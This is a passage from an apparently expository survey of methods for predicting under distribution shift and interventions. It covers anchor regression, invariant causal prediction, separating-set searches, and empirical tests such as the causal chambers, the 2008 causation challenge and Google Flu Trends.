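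Least squares on pooled source data already gives some protection if the source domains differ. Pfister and colleagues show that the weights on features outside the stable blanket shrink towards zero as the interventions in the source data become stronger. In the two-hospital example, pooling gives Z a weight of 1/(1.25 + s²), which is minimax for shifts no larger than s. Anchor regression is useful when the modeller expects larger shifts than the source data contain. The modeller must judge how much larger future shifts will be, and so cannot determine the right γ from the source data.

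If the source hospitals all measured Z in the same way, no value of γ would protect against a later shift in Z. Weak variation is also a problem. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) tests anchor regression on simulated data in which the anchor moves an unstable effect of Y by at most 0.3. It also tests DRIG, the method of *Causality-oriented robustness*, which extends anchor regression to a wider range of additive interventions. Even with tuning parameters chosen optimally in hindsight, both methods give estimates much further from the causal coefficients than the paper's own estimators do.

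Rare shifts raise a similar difficulty because the penalty averages over the source data. If one hospital in a hundred shifts Z by 5, the average squared shift is about 0.25, the same as if every hospital shifted it by 0.5. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) points out this problem and proposes a version of the method to protect against such shifts.

Other recent work goes beyond linear models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) combines the anchor penalty with boosted decision trees and applies the combined method to intensive-care data. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025), Sola, Bühlmann and Shen prove what they believe is the first such guarantee for nonlinear models under shifts of limited size. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk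 is only partially identified* (2025) covers cases where the source data do not fully determine the worst-case risk.

### When a few target outcomes are known

Minimax methods are designed for a range of target domains, but a modeller usually has to predict in just one. Kostin and colleagues ask how much a few target cases with known Y can help when there is plenty of source data.

Knowing the causal graph is not enough to determine which feature set will do best in a particular target domain. Kostin and colleagues construct a linear model with d features in which the intervention acts on only one, and the modeller knows which. Depending on how that feature's mechanism changes, any of at least 2^(d−1) + 1 feature sets could have the lowest target risk. With ten features, that is at least 513 of the 1,024 possible sets.

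Their method starts with a list of candidate feature sets, which may come from partial knowledge of the graph or may simply include every subset. It fits a linear model to the source data for each candidate and splits the labelled target cases into two halves. The rest of the procedure has two steps:

1. Fit a model to the first half of the target cases alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's to be explained by estimation error. If no candidate survives, use the target-only model.
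2. On the second half, form a weighted average of the surviving candidates that favours those with low error. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

The first step guards against negative transfer, in which source data make predictions worse than target data alone would.

With M surviving candidates and n labelled target cases, the procedure can match the best candidate if every other candidate's target risk is higher by at least a constant times (log M)/n. The best candidate must also predict nearly as well as the best linear model for the target, and n must be somewhat larger than the number of features. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases has a weaker guarantee, which requires a gap of order √((log M)/n). Ignoring constants, these gaps are 0.12 and 0.35 for 512 candidates and 50 cases. The smaller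 gap is enough because two models with similar predictions also make similar errors, so we can estimate the difference between their risks more precisely than either risk.

Kostin and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method, even with unlimited source data. If two candidates differ in target risk by Δ and there are fewer than about 1/Δ labelled target cases, then for some pairs of domains the method has a fixed chance of producing a model whose target risk is at least Δ/8 above that of the best possible linear model. Their proof covers two candidates, and it is an open question whether the required gap must grow with log M when there are more.

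In linear models with additive shifts, the gap in risk between invariant and other feature sets grows with the square of the shift, so a few cases are enough to recognize a large shift. In the running example, suppose the modeller picks whichever of {X} and {X, Z} has the lower average squared error on labelled target cases. By a normal approximation, the modeller needs about 20 cases to choose correctly 95% of the time when δ = 1.5, and nearly 500 when δ = 1.2, which is closer to the crossover. However, the wrong choice at δ = 1.2 raises the risk by only 0.12.

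A modeller who knows that the intervention only added constants can do better still. They can estimate the source model's constant bias by averaging its errors on m labelled target cases, and correcting for it gives an expected risk of 0.2(1 + 1/m). With five cases the expected risk is 0.24, whatever the size of the shift and even if the intervention acted on Y.

### Tests of the method

Kostin and colleagues first simulated their earlier example with two causes and two effects of Y, in which the full source model outperforms the best invariant set until the shift t reaches 1.22. They used 1,000 source cases and either four or eight labelled target cases, and repeated the simulation 3,000 times.

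For small shifts, the procedure followed the full model. For large shifts, its risk settled at 1/2, the risk of the best invariant set, even when the candidates were all 16 subsets of the features. For intermediate shifts, four cases were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and the risk rose above 1/2, more so with more candidates. Eight cases reduced this excess considerably.

Another version of the example has two source domains that differ only in one cause. Eight feature sets then look invariant in the source data, but only two of them are still invariant in the target. The risks of the other six grow with t², so a few labelled cases can rule them out after a large shift. A large shift doesn't make it easier to tell the two safe sets apart, because their risks stay at 1 and 1/2.

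The researchers also used measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with known causal structure. They trained on three source domains of 10,000 measurements each and tested on a domain with a strong intervention. Averaged over 50 runs, the ordinary source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and a model restricted to the features shared by every set that looked invariant. The new procedure had low error with few labelled cases, and with more it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error.

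In a third experiment, 21 candidate linear models, built on the output of a pretrained image network, predicted brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. Training methods designed to find invariant predictors gave nearly the same model as ordinary training, and all of these models had high errors in the target domain. The researchers attribute this to source domains that were too similar and image features that were too flexible. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer, which the new procedure avoided. These results come from only five runs. In all the experiments on real data, the researchers also set the procedure's cutoffs by a rule of thumb that their theorem does not cover.

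Their last data set records the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene as Y. The source data came from untreated cells and from three experiments that each suppressed one gene, and the target was the experiment with the largest shift. Every feature set failed a test for invariance across the source domains. The researchers attributed this to the many unmeasured genes and possibly nonlinear relationships. They therefore had to consider all 512 subsets of the other nine genes and choose among them using between 5 and 60 labelled target cases.

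## Finding transferable features when the causal graph is unknown

A modeller who knows the causal graph can find a separating set by tracing paths. Usually the graph is unknown, and the modeller cannot test invariance directly because the target data lack Y. Every method that works without target values of Y relies on an assumption instead of this test.

*An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) makes quite specific assumptions. It takes the graph as given, with linear equations and Gaussian noise. It lets the equation for Y change but assumes that the equations for Y's effects stay the same. In the running example, a change in the average of Z − X would then have to come from Y. The method estimates the new equation for Y from unlabelled target data and fills in each missing Y with its expected value. If the intervention had shifted Z,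 this correction would be wrong. When the graph is unknown, a method needs more general assumptions.

### A search for separating sets

Magliacane and colleagues avoid testing invariance. They test other relations between the variables and work out which feature sets must be separating if the results are correct. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the source risk of every feature set and sort the sets from lowest to highest risk.
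2. Test which variables are independent of each other, given various other variables. Tests that involve Y use source data only, and the rest use data from both domains.
3. Translate the test results and the assumptions into logical rules, and give them to a solver, a program that works out which statements follow from such rules.
4. Go down the sorted list and use the first set that the solver can show to separate C from Y. If there is none, make no prediction.

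A given set S may be separating in every graph that fits the rules, in none of them, or in only some. Using S is justified only if it is separating in all of them, but this does not require knowing which graph is correct.

Real test results contain errors and can contradict each other, so the solver weights each result by the strength of its statistical evidence. It then computes a confidence that S is separating, and the method accepts the first set with positive confidence. If the assumptions hold and the independence tests are reliable in large samples, the probability of misjudging a set falls to zero as the data grow.

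A modeller who has to make a prediction can use another method when this one gives no answer. That may happen often, as it did in 79 of 200 cases in the paper's main simulation.

### What the method assumes

The domain indicator C must be external to the system, meaning that it has no causes among the measured variables and shares no hidden cause with them. This is plausible when an experimenter assigns a drug at random but doubtful when doctors choose whom to treat.

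The method also needs faithfulness, because it relies on the absence of a dependence to rule out an open path. If a small sample hides a weak dependence, the solver may reach a false conclusion.

Any independence involving Y in the source domain must also hold in the target domain. An intervention may remove arrows from the graph, as a hard intervention does, but it must not create new dependences. Suppose the source hospitals assigned a treatment at random and the target hospitals assign it according to the diagnosis Y. The treatment and the diagnosis are independent in the source domain but not in the target domain, so the assumption fails.

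Finally, C must not act directly on Y. Magliacane and colleagues consider this reasonable in gene-knockout experiments, which disable one gene at a time and measure the activity of many. Knocking out a gene directly affects only that gene's activity, so the assumption holds as long as Y is the activity of a different gene. The assumption is much harder to defend for a drug with unknown side effects.

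A modeller can sometimes confirm from the data that C does not act on Y. This requires an effect of Y that is independent of C given features that Y does not influence. In the earlier example with a second effect, W = Y + N_W, the difference W − X averages zero in both domains. If C had shifted Y directly, the shift would have carried over to W and changed this average, unless another change cancelled it exactly. To use this test, the modeller must already know that W is an effect of Y.

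### How a second intervention identifies a safe feature

Source data alone cannot distinguish X → Y → Z from the reversed chain, so the solver needs some other source of information. In their second example, Magliacane and colleagues add another context variable, C2, which varies within the source data. It could be the dose of a second drug, or the laboratory that took the measurements. In the notation of the running example, the tests on source data give three results:

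- C2 and Y are dependent.
- C2 and Y are independent given X.
- C2 and Z are independent given Y.

The running example produces this pattern if half of the source mice receive a diet that raises X by 1. Y is then also 1 higher on average in the diet group. Among mice with the same X, the diet makes no difference to Y, and among mice with the same Y, it makes no difference to Z.

These three results are enough to show that {X} is separating. Since nothing in the system influences C2, every path from C2 to a measured variable starts with an arrow out of C2. With C fixed, such a path can make C2 and Y dependent only if all its arrows point towards Y. So C2 is a cause of Y.

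Conditioning on X removes the dependence between C2 and Y, so the effect of C2 on Y must pass through X. X and Y also can't have a hidden confounder, because X would then be a collider between C2 and the confounder, which would make C2 and Y dependent given X. Gregory Cooper had already used this pattern in 1997 to discover causal relations.

Z cannot be a cause of Y, because C2 and Z are independent given Y. If Z caused Y, Y would be a collider on the path C2 → X → Y ← Z, and conditioning on Y would make C2 and Z dependent. The same argument rules out a hidden confounder of Z and Y. Without this result, the intervention might affect Y through C → Z → Y, so predicting Y from X alone would not be safe.

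C has no arrow into Y by assumption, so its effect could reach Y only through X or Z. Conditioning on X blocks the path through X. Z has no influence on Y, so the path through Z is blocked as long as the model leaves Z out. {X} therefore separates C from Y in every graph that fits the three results.

The method would prefer {X, Z}, which has a lower source risk, if that set were also separating. The modeller can check this with unlabelled target data. If cases with the same X have different values of Z in the two domains, then C acts on Z and {X, Z} is not separating. Otherwise, {X, Z} is separating and the method uses it. The modeller therefore gets a risk of 0.2 when the intervention does not act on Z and a risk of 1 when it does. This reasoning assumes that C does not act on Y.

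### Testing invariance across source domains

When Y is known in several source domains, the modeller can test directly for invariance between them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses such tests to find the causes of Y. It assumes that for some feature set S*, Y is the same linear function of the features in S* in every domain, plus noise that is independent of those features and has the same distribution everywhere. The direct causes of Y meet this condition if there are no hidden confounders and no intervention acts on Y.

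Invariant causal prediction fits a regression for every feature set and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all domains. It returns only the features that are in every set that passes. At a significance level of 5%, S* passes the test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the result contains no feature outside S*. The modeller does not need to know which variables the interventions changed.

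Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout data. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when other genes had been knocked out than when none had, so the test rejected the empty feature set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, there was no significant difference between the two conditions, so the test accepted the set containing that gene.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues apply similar tests, but from the accepted sets they choose the one with the lowest error on held-out source data, whether or not its features are causes. They assume that some feature set is invariant across the source domains and that it remains invariant in the target domain. Source data can be used to test only the first assumption. They believe that no useful prediction for an unseen domain is possible without an assumption of this kind.

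The following table compares the three methods in the running example with unlimited data. The intervention in the target domain shifts both X and Z. The rows differ in which variables had already shifted between the source domains.

| Shifted between source domains | Sets invariant across sources | Invariant causal prediction | Most predictive invariant set | Separating-set method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
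| Neither | all four | no features | {X, Z} | abstains |
| X only | {X}, {X, Z} | {X} | {X, Z} | {X} |
| Z only | no features, {X} | no features | {X} | abstains |
| X and Z | {X} | {X} | {X} | {X} |

The "X only" row is Magliacane and colleagues' second example. The best predictor using both features is the same in every source domain, so {X, Z} passes the invariance test and predicts better there than {X}. The target intervention then shifts Z for the first time, so {X, Z} is no longer safe. The test gives no protection here because no source domain contained this kind of intervention. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can only exclude features whose distribution shifts between the source domains.

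Invariant causal prediction gives the right answer in the "X only" row, but it is too conservative to be a good prediction method. A model with no features has a target risk of 2 + a², where a is the shift in X. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that the method always returns the empty set of features when all the source domains are identical.

Magliacane and colleagues' separating-set method abstains in the "Z only" row because the graph X ← Y → Z fits all the test results equally well. In that graph, X is an effect of Y, so using it would open a path from C to Y. Abstaining avoids a wrong choice but misses {X}, which would have been safe.

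Invariance tests can also miss real differences between domains when data are limited. Suppose Z shifts by only 0.1 between two source domains. The average error of the model with both features then differs by about 0.08 between them, while its errors have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The modeller would need roughly 490 cases from each domain for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. With fewer cases, the test will often accept {X, Z}.

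The choice of test also matters. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest Levene's test, which compares the variance of the errors between domains, and a kernel-based test, which can detect other differences in their distribution. In the running example, an additive shift in Z changes the mean of the errors but not their variance, so Levene's test would miss it at any sample size.

A more cautious option, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also mention, is to report the predictions from all the accepted sets. For a target case with X = 1 and Z = 4, the prediction is 1 using {X} and 3.4 using {X, Z}. The modeller can't tell from this gap which prediction is right, but can see that the choice of features matters for this case.

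### The cost of searching

Magliacane and colleagues' implementation could handle about seven variables on a laptop. Seven variables allow more than a billion causal graphs without loops, even with no hidden confounders. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' search requires less computation because it only runs a regression and a test for each feature set. It took 0.067 seconds with 6 features and 1.57 seconds with 10. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so at the same speed, 30 features would take about 19 days and 40 would take over 50 years.

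To avoid the full search, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also propose adding or removing one feature at a time, which took 1.21 seconds with 30 features but has no theoretical guarantee. Alternatively, the lasso can reduce the number of features before the search. In large samples, this does not discard any of the best invariant set if the lasso keeps all of Y's Markov blanket, because under their assumptions the best set lies within it.

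*Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi, 2021) introduces SCTL, a method that extends the same idea to graphs with hidden confounders. SCTL first finds the Markov blanket of Y. If the blanket contains no context variable, SCTL uses the whole blanket to predict Y. Otherwise, it looks for subsets of the blanket that make Y independent of the context variables and chooses the one with the lowest error in the source domain. Markov blankets often have ten members or fewer, which leaves at most 1,024 subsets to test. Magliacane and colleagues' method ran for 72 hours on 12 variables and crashed without a result.

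But the smaller search does not provide the missing test, because source data cannot show whether C belongs to the blanket. In Magliacane and colleagues' second example, the source blanket of Y is {X, Z}. It does not contain C2, which affects Y only through X. SCTL would therefore return {X, Z}, the same unsafe set that selection by source fit favors. Javidian and colleagues discuss this problem and suggest using any target cases with known Y, or a method for missing data.

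One test of SCTL used diabetes records, with patients under 50 as the source domain and older patients as the target. A model using only delayed healing and partial paresis (muscle weakness) had a mean squared error of 0.221 in the older group, compared with 0.29 for a model that also used blurred vision and general weakness. The causal explanation is less convincing than the improvement itself. In that explanation, delayed healing and paresis are possible contributors to diabetes, but doctors usually regard them as consequences. The researchers also did not know the true graph.

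A second test used the 100,000 highest-ranked of about 400,000 variables in a colorectal cancer dataset. SCTL reached 96.3% accuracy with 80 features when it used one algorithm to find the Markov blanket, and 88.1% with 167 features when it used another. AdaBoost, a standard classifier that ignores causal structure, reached 96.9%.

SCTL is fast because it relies on the Markov blanket being small. Probably no fast method works in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard, even for linear models, to decide whether two domains have any non-empty feature set with the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm, and most computer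 scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The problem remains hard even with unlimited data, since Gu and colleagues assume that the modeller knows the exact variances and covariances in both domains. It also remains hard when the data determine a unique best invariant prediction, and when every other feature set varies strongly between the domains. Ordinary feature selection is easier because methods such as the lasso quickly give reasonable predictions even when they do not find the best set. For invariant prediction, Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee even a reasonable approximation in the worst case, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly.

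### Recent alternatives to an exact search

Gu and colleagues propose a compromise that penalizes unstable features instead of excluding them. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

```
average squared error over the source domains + γ · Σ wⱼ|βⱼ|
```

The weight wⱼ measures how much predictions vary between source domains when the model includes feature j. A separate setting limits how many feature combinations the method examines to compute this weight. With γ = 0, the method is least squares on the pooled data. With a large enough γ, it recovers the causal coefficients if the source domains differ enough and it examines enough combinations.

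Suppose we penalize only Z in the running example, with penalty weight w, and the source domains differ too little to affect the least-squares fit. The best coefficient on Z is then 0.8 − 0.4γw until it reaches zero at γw = 2, and X receives the remaining weight. Anchor regression also shrinks the coefficient on Z, but never to exactly zero.

Intermediate values of γ are useful when a relation varies between domains but does not disappear. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, a pattern that holds for 95% of the animals in one source domain and 70% in the other. An invariant model ignores the background because the strength of this pattern varies. Ignoring the background is best if the pattern reverses in the target domain, but it loses useful information if most cows there still stand on grass.

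Malarkkan and colleagues also treat stability as a matter of degree. Their method, CGDFS, generates feature sets with a diffusion model, the kind of generative model used for images. It favours sets whose loss is low on average and varies little between source domains. Invariant causal prediction influences which sets the diffusion model learns to generate, but does not exclude any.

Of the eight selection methods compared, CGDFS scored best on all 12 data sets. On the Boston housing data, its mean squared error was 15.1, compared with 16.2 for invariant causal prediction and 18.1 for the lasso. The domains came from splitting the data or transforming some features, so the results do not show how the method performs under a real intervention. The comparison also lacks a model that uses all the features.

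CGDFS can also fail to detect instability because it fits a separate predictor in each source domain. If one source domain reverses the effect of Y on Z, as in an earlier example, each domain's own predictor still has a risk of 0.2, so the loss does not vary, even though neither predictor would work in the other domain. Equal losses show that the features are equally informative in both domains, which is a weaker property than invariance.

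*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking a trained model. The method replaces the values of one feature with values from a reference domain and measures how much the model's predictions change on average. After repeating this for at least two other domains, it scores the feature by how much the size of the change varies between them. A score of zero marks the feature as causal, and a positive score marks it as spurious.

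In a linear model, a feature's coefficient cancels out of its score, so the score depends only on how the feature's distribution differs between domains, not on Y. Vlontzos and colleagues therefore have to assume that the distributions of causal features stay the same while those of spurious features shift. The shifts must also differ in size, because the score is zero if one domain shifts a spurious feature up by 1 and another shifts it down by 1.

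When these conditions held in simulations with at least five domains, the score separated causal from spurious features perfectly. On bike-rental data, it recovered six of the eight features that the researchers classed as causal. Average temperature differed by 6 to 9 °C between the domains in those data, so the score would count temperature as unstable even if warm weather makes people cycle more. The same problem would arise in the running example if several source domains differed only in how far an intervention shifts X. The score would mark X as spurious, although {X} is the only feature set that remains safe when the target intervention shifts both X and Z.

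## Experiments and cases where an intervention is known to have occurred

To test these ideas, researchers need a target domain where they know someone has intervened and can look up Y afterwards. Few data sets offer both. Existing tests use a laboratory device, simulations, mice, a public contest and services that people relied on.

### A light sensor in a laboratory device

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices, described in *The Causal Chambers*, to supply real data with a known causal graph. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. The other is the light tunnel that Kostin and colleagues used. It has red, green and blue LEDs at one end, two rotating polarizing filters further along, and light sensors before, between and after the filters. An onboard computer can set 32 of the tunnel's 41 variables, including the exposure times of the sensors.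 They checked the graph with randomized experiments.

In one experiment, they predicted the infrared reading of the first sensor, which sits between the LEDs and the first filter. They fitted linear regressions to 100 measurements from ordinary conditions, using five feature sets:

- the red LED setting;
- the red and green settings;
- all three LED settings;
- all three LED settings and the visible-light reading of the same sensor;
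- five other sensor readings and no LED settings.

They then measured each model's mean absolute error on 1,000 new measurements taken under the same conditions, and on 1,000 more under each of several interventions. The interventions changed the brightness of the LEDs, the exposure times or the angle of the first filter.

The LED settings are causes of the infrared reading. The other sensor readings respond to the same light but are neither causes nor effects of the infrared reading, so they are proxies for that light, as stained fingers are for smoking. The visible-light reading can add information about the infrared reading even when the LED settings are known, probably because it also picks up light from two small LEDs beside the sensor that the model leaves out.

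The model with all three LED settings had the most stable error across conditions. Models that included other sensor readings did better in the training conditions, but worse wherever an intervention changed those readings. A longer exposure raises a sensor's visible-light reading even though the light is the same, and turning the first filter changes the readings of the sensors behind it. Neither intervention changes the infrared reading at the first sensor, but a model that uses the altered readings predicts that it will change.

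A model that always predicted the training average had the same error in every condition except those that changed the LED settings. Similarly, in the running example, a model with no features is safe when the intervention acts on Z but not when it acts on X.

This experiment confirms the theory on physical equipment with real sensor noise. It does not show that anyone could have found the safe features from data, because the researchers already knew the causal graph. Gamella and colleagues also warn that success on their devices may not carry over to larger and more complex systems.

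In their wind tunnel experiment, they trained a neural network to predict the position of a hatch. The training data were 4,000 pressure curves, each recorded after a brief burst from the intake fan. The network could fail after a change as small as setting the barometer to use eight readings per measurement instead of four, which would normally count as an improvement.

### Simulated systems and knockout mice

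When the graph is unknown, a method can fail by choosing the wrong features. Magliacane and colleagues tested their separating-set method on 200 simulated systems, each with three measured variables, linear equations, Gaussian noise and up to two hidden confounders. Each system had two interventions, one of which defined the target domain and, as the method requires, never acted directly on Y.

The comparison isolates the contribution of the causal step. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, scored every feature set on source data. The baseline used the best-scoring set, while the separating-set method used the best-scoring set among those it classified as separating. The separating-set method returned an answer in 121 of the 200 systems.

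The researchers multiplied the effects of the interventions by factors from 0.1 to 100. The baseline predicted better at 0.1, but the separating-set method did better at larger factors, and its advantage grew with the size of the intervention.

The earlier arithmetic explains why the baseline won at 0.1. At that setting, the direct effect of an intervention was typically about as large as the standard deviation of the noise. In the running example, dropping Z lowers the risk only if the shift exceeds the standard deviation of Z among cases with the same X, which is larger than the standard deviation of Z's noise alone.

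Accuracy was low with 100 cases per domain and improved for both methods with 1,000. The separating-set method improved more because its independence tests became more reliable. More data can therefore help a modeller find a safe feature set.

These errors cover only the 121 systems in which the method gave an answer, so its overall benefit is unclear. The simulations were also built to satisfy most of the method's assumptions.

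The same paper includes a harder test on data from real mice. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium disables single genes in mice and records the consequences. Magliacane and colleagues took 16 blood-related measurements from 441 ordinary mice and from about 10 mutants for each of 13 gene knockouts. They assembled these into 1,000 small data sets. Each contained three of the measurements for the ordinary mice and for the mutants from two knockouts. One knockout served as the target domain, where the researchers hid the values of one measurement and tried to predict them. The method abstained in 170 data sets and performed about as well as the baseline in the other 830.

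This result is weak evidence against the method, partly because the samples were small. A test at the 5% level comparing 10 mutants with 441 ordinary mice has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so the tests probably missed many real changes. The 1,000 data sets also reuse the same 130 or so mutants, so they are far from independent.

Third, the assumption that the intervention does not act directly on Y is doubtful here. The three variables in this test were blood measurements, not gene activities, and the loss of a gene could affect any of them directly.

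### The 2008 Causation and Prediction Challenge

*Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) reports a public contest in which many teams worked on the same question. It had four tasks, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The training data and one test set came from the undisturbed system. In two further test sets, an external agent had manipulated some of the variables. Entrants submitted their predictions and the list of features they had used, without seeing the test outcomes. The call for entries, *Causality challenge* (Guyon, 2008), describes the data as either real or imitations of real data.

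*LUCAS and LUCAP*, a guide to the contest's practice data on lung cancer, describes a dataset in which the agent chose the values of four variables: smoking, yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder. This cut each variable off from its own causes, so yellow fingers no longer gave any information about smoking. As a result, the outcome's Markov blanket shrank.

The contest scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

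*Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM* (Chang and Lin, 2008) describes an entry with no causal component. Chang and Lin trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and ranked the features by the size of their weights. They did not adapt their models to the manipulated test sets and ignored the list of manipulated features that the organizers supplied for two tasks, REGED and MARTI. In the table, the brackets after each score show the organizers' estimate of the best achievable score, which they based on causal knowledge that the entrants lacked.

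| Task | Features | Training cases | Natural test set | Manipulated set 1 | Manipulated set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | 999 | 500 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.956 (0.998) | 0.839 (0.954) |
| SIDO | 4,932 | 12,678 | 0.943 (0.947) | 0.752 (0.789) | 0.624 (0.767) |
| CINA | 132 | 16,033 | 0.972 (0.979) | 0.845 (0.898) | 0.816 (0.891) |
| MARTI | 1,024 | 500 | 0.991 (1.000) | 0.921 (0.954) | 0.761 (0.827) |

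Scores fell under manipulation in every task. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because a manipulated effect no longer contains information about the outcome. In SIDO, even the best reachable score dropped from 0.947 to 0.767. But Chang and Lin's scores also fell further behind the best reachable score, from within 0.01 of it on all four natural test sets to between 0.07 and 0.14 below it on the second manipulated sets.

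Even so, they came first in REGED and CINA, second in SIDO and third in MARTI, ahead of some entrants who used more complicated methods of causal discovery. Two contest rules helped them. The ranking used the average over the three test sets, including the natural one, where causal knowledge gives little advantage. Entrants could also submit predictions from their top 1, 2, 4, 8 features and so on, and the organizers counted whichever number of features did best on the test set.

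That second rule made a large difference in CINA. On the second manipulated set, the top four features scored 0.816, the best result of any entrant, while a support vector machine using all 132 features scored 0.610. Chang and Lin suggest that the four may be direct causes of the outcome. Cross-validation on the training data had favoured 64 features, so a modeller without the test outcomes would have had no reason to choose only four.

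Their results on the practice data show that source fit can be a poor guide to performance after an intervention. They compared four ordinary ways of ranking 143 features. All four methods scored between 0.9696 and 0.9702 on the natural test set, but their scores on the second manipulated set were 0.92, 0.87, 0.75 and 0.60.

*Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression* (Cawley, 2008) compared causal feature selection with an ordinary selection method and with using all features. The classifier was always ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The causal methods were meant to identify the outcome's Markov blanket, or its direct causes and direct effects. On the contest's data sets, causal selection did not significantly improve accuracy.

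Cawley calls this somewhat surprising, but the earlier arguments give two reasons to expect it. First, the Markov blanket includes the effects of Y, so selecting it gives no protection against intervention. Second, direct causes are safer only if the algorithm identifies them correctly, and mistakes are likely with 500 training cases and about 1,000 features, as in REGED and MARTI.

Brown and Tsamardinos (2008) describe the steps a fully causal entry required in *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation*. They first looked for the Markov blanket and reduced the problem to a manageable size. Next they worked out which variables had arrows between them, which way the arrows pointed, and which associations were causal rather than due to hidden confounders. Only then could they determine the Markov blanket in the manipulated system. A mistake at one stage could carry over into later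 ones.

Knowing which features the agent had manipulated may have been more useful than a better estimate of the graph. In a master's thesis, *Causal feature selection for predicting interventions*, Van Buggenhout (2016) applied a three-stage method to REGED. The method selects a small set of features, tries to detect which of them the agent manipulated, and removes the harmful ones. Van Buggenhout reports significantly better predictions than with classical feature selection.

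We can learn little from the contest about how large errors can become, because AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the cases. In the running example, a shift in Z raises every prediction from {X, Z} by the same amount, so their order, and therefore an AUC-style score, would stay the same however large the squared error became.

### Google Flu Trends and a change of hospital records

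In services that people use, nobody controls the intervention, and several things usually change at once. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated current flu levels from what people searched for. Its developers compared 50 million common search terms with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. They were selecting features by their fit in the source domain, and the prediction was anti-causal because flu leads people to search.

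*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and more than double the official figures in early 2013. The suspected cause was Google's changes to its search service. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

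Another proposed explanation is alarming news coverage, which can also make healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but argue that one season of alarm cannot explain errors that lasted more than two years. Either way, something other than flu changed how often people searched, which corresponds to an intervention on Z in the running example.

A third possibility is overfitting. The developers chose among 50 million terms using only 1,152 data points, so some terms may have matched the figures by chance. More source data would have reduced overfitting but would not have corrected for a later change in the search service. The case is therefore consistent with the argument but does not prove it. Lazer and colleagues also found that combining the estimates with recent official figures made them more accurate, as expected when outcomes from the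 target domain are available.

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied an intervention with a clearer date, a Boston hospital's switch to a new records system in 2008. The new system stored many of the same measurements under different labels. They trained models on older intensive-care records and tested them on later ones. After the switch, the AUC of a random forest that predicted deaths fell by 0.29.

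The researchers then grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that a heart rate from either system counted as the same feature. With these features, the AUC fell by only 0.06. Most of the original fall therefore came from how the hospital recorded the features, and the researchers reduced it by repairing the features rather than dropping them. Treatments and patients may have changed over the same years, so the remaining fall has no single clear cause.

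### Large pretrained forecasting models

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether large models trained on varied data learn to allow for interventions. The test used four time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many series that can forecast a new one without further training. The user supplies the history of an outcome, such as sales, and the planned future values of a control variable, such as price. Subtracting the forecasts under two price plans appears to give the effect of switching between them.

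The same difficulty arose earlier with a hidden confounder. If a shop has always raised its prices when demand was high, a high price indicates high demand in the old records, but it no longer does once the shop sets prices by a plan instead of in response to demand.

Bai simulated series in which raising X by 1 immediately raised Y by 1. In some series, a common cause U affected both X and Y. In others, X was random. A model that estimated the effect correctly would give the same answer from either kind of history. Bai calls the difference between the two answers the confounding gap. For a regression of Y on X alone, with no dependence on the past, it is

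```
gap = (effect of U on Y) × Cov(U, X) / Var(X)
```

In the earlier example with U, the gap is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, the difference between the source coefficient of 1.5 and the true effect of 1. Bai derives similar formulas for series in which each value also depends on the previous one, and uses least squares as the baseline.

| Model | Gap relative to least squares, U hidden | Share of gap left when U's future values are supplied |
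|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 0% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.26 | 88% |

When U is hidden, no method can recover the effect from the history alone, so a gap doesn't by itself show a flaw in the models. But three of the four models had a larger gap than least squares. The test with U's future values is more informative because the effect can then be estimated. Least squares removed the whole gap, Chronos-2 removed less than half, and the others removed little or none. TiRex-2 also had a separate problem. When U strongly affected Y, it barely responded to X, and it estimated an effect of 0.09 instead of 1 even from randomized histories.

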